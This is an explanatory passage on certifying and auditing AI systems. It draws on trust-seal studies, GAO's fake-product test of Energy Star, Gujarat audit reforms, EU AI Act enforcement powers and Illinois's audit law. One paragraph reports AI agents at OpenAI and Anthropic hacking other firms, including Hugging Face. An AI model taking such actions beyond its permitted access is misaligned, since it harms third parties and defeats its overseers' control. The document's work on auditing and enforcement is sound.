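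TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early version of the study, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful site had to make changes first. Both points can be true without contradicting Edelman, because turning away some bad applicants doesn't make the rest better than average. A better objection is that SiteAdvisor tested for behaviour that TRUSTe's rules allowed, such as sending subscribers hundreds of e-mails a week. But visitors who saw a "trust" seal probably expected a site not to flood them with junk mail, even if the rules allowed it. A separate concern is that Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

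BBBOnLine, a competitor, examined applicants more closely, and only 3 of the 287 sites with its privacy seal were untrustworthy. That number is too small to show that the stricter seal worked, and among sites with sign-up forms or downloads the estimate suggested the opposite. The scheme had a backlog of applicants and eventually stopped accepting new ones. A strict label can be at a commercial disadvantage when applicants are free to choose an easier one.

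### A petrol-powered alarm clock

In 2009 and 2010, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for the US Congress, tested Energy Star, the government's label for energy-efficient products. Its investigators set up four fake companies and sought the label for 20 products that did not exist. According to GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010), Energy Star approved 15, rejected two and never responded about the other three. It approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes. It also approved a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator, and an "air cleaner" whose photograph showed a feather duster attached to a space heater.

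Only four of the 20 products needed confirmation from an independent third party. Officials checked for this confirmation for two of them, a fan and a light bulb, and rejected both. For the air cleaner, they accepted an e-mail from the fake company saying that the product met the safety standard. The requirement for independent testing was therefore useful only when officials contacted the tester.

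GAO chose the products to probe for weaknesses, so the result does not mean that three-quarters of Energy Star products were fraudulent. GAO also did not examine the programme's later checks on products in shops. Energy Star's managers told GAO that they already planned to require independent tests for most kinds of product.

### What carries over to AI

Gujarat auditors had to report numbers that anyone with the right equipment could measure again, and much of what they reported was still false. AI assessors have more discretion, because they choose the questions, judge the answers and decide how hard to try to break the system. There is little reason to expect less bias from them under the same incentives, and their bias would be harder to detect.

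In Gujarat, half of the repeat measurements took place more than ten days after the original audit. A hosted model can change completely in that time, so a repeat test could make an honest assessor look dishonest. The second laboratory should either run its tests within hours of the first or use an archived copy of the model whose hash matches that of the model first tested.

A 20% chance of a repeat test for each system would also deter habitual leniency more than it would deter occasional favours. An assessor that wrongly passed ten systems in a year would have about an 89% chance of having at least one of them retested, compared with 20% if it wrongly passed only one.

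Random assignment needs a pool of competent assessors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while only one or two notified bodies may be qualified to assess an AI system that recognises emotions. Honest reporting also needs consequences. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten. A provider with a voluntary AI label usually risks losing only the label.

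GAO's method may work even better for AI than for appliances. A certification scheme could secretly give its assessors a version of the parcel assistant that approves any refund if the customer asks three times, and see which assessors notice. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal of this kind, in which whoever commissions an inspection changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. The scheme should plant a fault that the agreed tests ought to reveal, since missing an extremely well-hidden fault is not evidence of leniency.

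### Checking a hosted system after launch

EU law allows market surveillance authorities to buy products under a cover identity, and the AI Act lets them do so remotely. To check the hiring tool, an authority could pose as an employer, open an ordinary account, and submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name. It should write new applications and spread them over several accounts and weeks, because the provider might recognise a sudden burst of familiar test material. A private tester who did the same might break the provider's terms of service. Brundage and colleagues recommend "safe harbors" that would protect good-faith researchers and auditors from legal action.

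Incident reports can reveal faults that outside testers would not think to look for. Once the high-risk rules apply, providers will normally have to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, and sooner for deaths or widespread harm. Reporting works well for a boiler that fails to cut off the gas, but less well for a hiring tool that unfairly rejects a few hundred people, because the provider and the applicants may not notice the unfairness.

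Complaints have a similar limit, but they cost little to collect, and users alerted Anthropic to its server faults in 2025. The TRUSTe case is a good reason not to send complaints only to a certifier that depends on the company's fees. Edelman suggests that regulators publish or count complaints about certified sites, as the US Department of Transportation does for airlines.

Inspections give an authority access to change logs, internal test results and staff. Timing matters more for a hosted system than for a factory, because the provider can replace the model as soon as it learns of an investigation. The authority should therefore record the system's answers before announcing the inspection, and the announcement should include an order to preserve the current version.

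If any of these checks reveals a serious fault, the assessor can suspend a live online label within minutes, and every customer who follows the link will see the new status. But when a GS body withdraws a certificate, the GS mark stays on kettles already sold. A suspension is also easy to reverse, so the assessor can act on weaker evidence than it would need for a product recall.

However, a copied logo can stay on the provider's own website after the label is suspended. GAO's fake companies could download Energy Star logos before the program had approved any of their products. For the parcel assistant, the courier's server could check the status page every hour and switch customers to human staff if the label was suspended.

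The assessor also has to be willing to suspend a paying client's label. The rules should specify in advance which test results lead to suspension, and someone other than the assessor should be able to order it.

### What the AI Office can demand

In July 2026, the European Union added Article 75a to the AI Act. The article sets out how the AI Office can investigate the AI systems it supervises, such as those that companies build on their own general-purpose models. National authorities supervise most other systems, including the small company's hiring tool.

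| Power | What the AI Office can do | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Information requests | Ask for documents and data | The company need not answer a "simple request"; a formal decision makes the answer compulsory |
| Inspections | Inspect remotely or on site, copy records, question staff and seal premises | It can enter only premises in the EU, and national law may require a court's permission |
| Access orders | Require a company to give access to its AI system and explain it | The text does not mention weights |
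| Retention orders | Require a company to keep relevant data and documents | An order can't recover a version that the company has already deleted |
| Outside experts | Appoint independent experts and auditors | Few people have the necessary skills |

For most violations, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum rises to €35 million or 7% for AI practices that the Act bans, and falls to €7.5 million or 1% for misleading answers. The Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover. For a company with annual sales of €3.65 billion, delaying an inspection could therefore cost up to €500,000 a day. The Office can recover the costs of its investigation from a company that breaks the rules.

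A company can instead offer commitments, which the Office may make binding before closing the case. The Office can reopen the case if the facts change materially or the company breaks its commitments. It must publish these decisions and any findings of non-compliance, so buyers can learn what the company agreed to fix.

Article 74(13) sets stricter conditions for access to source code. An authority can see a high-risk system's code only after a reasoned request. The code must be necessary for assessing conformity, and tests and checks based on the provider's data and documents must have been exhausted or proved insufficient. The article doesn't mention weights either. A provider could argue that weights deserve at least as much protection as code. The AI Office could reply that an order for access to an "AI system" naturally includes its most important component. The Office's argument seems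 stronger, but the wording doesn't settle the question.

These powers may still be slow compared with the systems they cover. If a national authority asks the AI Office to investigate a suspected violation, the Office has up to four months to decide whether to act. The high-risk requirements also don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so the Office can't yet use Article 75a to check a CE marking on an AI system.

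The first major test of the AI Act's enforcement involves incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office was looking into them in October 2026, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies' AI agents had hacked other firms and that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies. The victims included Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, and that formal investigations could open that month. The Commission's separate powers over general-purpose models seem more relevant here than Article 75a, but the case will give an early indication of how much European regulators can establish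 beyond a closed-model company's own account of events.

### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois will be the first US state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The governor signed the law, SB 315, in July 2026, and the audits begin in January 2028. The requirement covers developers that build the most advanced models and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Advocates had pushed for the same requirement in California and New York, but neither state's final law included it, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

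The auditor checks whether the developer follows its own published safety framework. That framework must cover areas including catastrophic risks, cybersecurity and the company's internal use of its models, according to the official summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). A developer that promises little can pass the audit more easily. The audit provides evidence about how the company manages risk but does not certify any particular model.

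Illinois bars the auditor from having a financial interest in the developer and requires a summary and a redacted report to be published within 30 days, according to the software distributor Carahsoft. The ban presumably doesn't cover the audit fee, because the developer still has to hire the auditor. Illinois has therefore kept the arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat, in which the audited company pays its auditor, though publication gives outsiders a chance to spot a superficial audit.

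Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a covered developer's revenue, and about the same as the lowest cost estimate for a level 2 audit on the AI Assurance Levels scale. Bad publicity is probably a stronger reason for these companies to comply than the fine.

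### Labels across borders

A company that sells an AI system in several countries would prefer to have it assessed only once. Under a mutual recognition agreement, two governments accept test reports or certificates from each other's assessors, but usually not each other's rules. A Canadian laboratory might test a product against EU requirements so that the maker doesn't need a second test in Europe. The AI Act allows assessors from countries that have such an agreement with the EU to work as notified bodies if they meet equivalent standards. Even under such an agreement, an Illinois audit would not qualify as an EU conformity assessment, because it checks a company against its own promises rather than the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

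Mutual recognition is harder for a hosted model than for a physical product such as a kettle, because the model may run on different chips in each region or have different filters to comply with local law. A certificate based on Canadian tests therefore needs evidence that European customers get the same configuration, or the laboratory has to test through a European account. Governments also need a way to tell each other quickly about suspensions, so that a label withdrawn in one country doesn't stay valid in another.

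*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes certifying jurisdictions instead of companies. A new international organisation would check whether each country's AI regulation meets agreed minimum standards. Other countries could then ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and stop exporting specialised AI chips to them. The proposal borrows from civil aviation, where an international body audits how well each country oversees its own airlines. Its main advantage for closed models is that the national regulator does the inspecting, so no foreign inspector needs to see a company's weights.

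Jurisdictional certification has several weaknesses. A country can have good laws and a regulator that rarely enforces them, so certifying the country is weak evidence about any one product. Countries may agree only on low standards, and an organisation that depends on its largest members would find it hard to refuse certification to the United States or China. The import ban would be hard to enforce because a customs officer can't tell from a shirt whether the factory used an uncertified model to plan its production. Poorer countries could lose access to markets because they can't afford a specialised regulator. Certifying countries could be a useful minimum for governments, but a buyer would still need a label for the product.

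### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | What it improves | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of assessors | A company can't shop for a lenient assessor | An office to run the scheme; new assessors must learn each system; developers lose control over who sees their secrets |
| Pooled fees | The assessor's pay no longer depends on the client | A levy on all applicants; disputes over the right fee; in Gujarat, the flat fee was almost twice the average market price |
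| Published reports | Outsiders can compare assessors and find weak tests | Time spent on redaction; a risk of revealing test questions or ways to attack the system |
| Liability for negligent assessments | A careless pass can cost the assessor money | Insurance and legal fees; narrower labels; assessors may refuse difficult clients |
| Public assessors | No commercial reason to please the applicant | Public money for staff and equipment; possible queues and political pressure |

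Published reports cost the least of these safeguards and are a sensible minimum for any label. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, and publishing a redacted version. They also propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modelled on the American body that has overseen the auditors of listed companies since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. Their other recommendations include disclosure of financial relationships and a waiting period before people move between AI companies and audit firms.

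Liability is hard to apply to a changing product. If a certified hiring tool turns out to discriminate, the assessor can argue that the provider changed it after the test. A record of the tested version would help a court decide who was at fault. Without one, the injured person has to prove both that the assessment was poor and that it covered the version that did the harm. Assessors can also try to avoid liability through their terms. TRUSTe's terms prohibited users from relying on its certifications, even though trust seals are meant to be relied on.

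Public assessors have no commercial conflict of interest, but they aren't necessarily careful. Two US government agencies ran Energy Star when it approved the petrol-powered alarm clock. A public laboratory may be most useful for repeating a random share of private assessors' tests, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. For level 1 audits of leading AI companies, repeating one in five in full would add an average of $60,000–120,000 per audit, based on Brundage and colleagues' estimates. Repeating only the most important tests would cost less.

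For the parcel assistant, published results and occasional repeat tests are probably enough. The hiring tool can do more harm to people who never chose it, so the case for assigned assessors and pooled fees is much stronger. Developers will object if an assessor they did not choose gets access to their weights. They should be able to reject an assessor for a specific conflict of interest or security problem, but the scheme should publish how often they do so.

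The EU already does part of this, because the Commission chooses the notified body for the few systems whose outside assessment the AI Office arranges. The EU could move closer to the arrangement that worked in Gujarat by setting the fee in advance, collecting it from the provider instead of letting the provider pay the body directly, and paying a second laboratory to repeat some of the tests.
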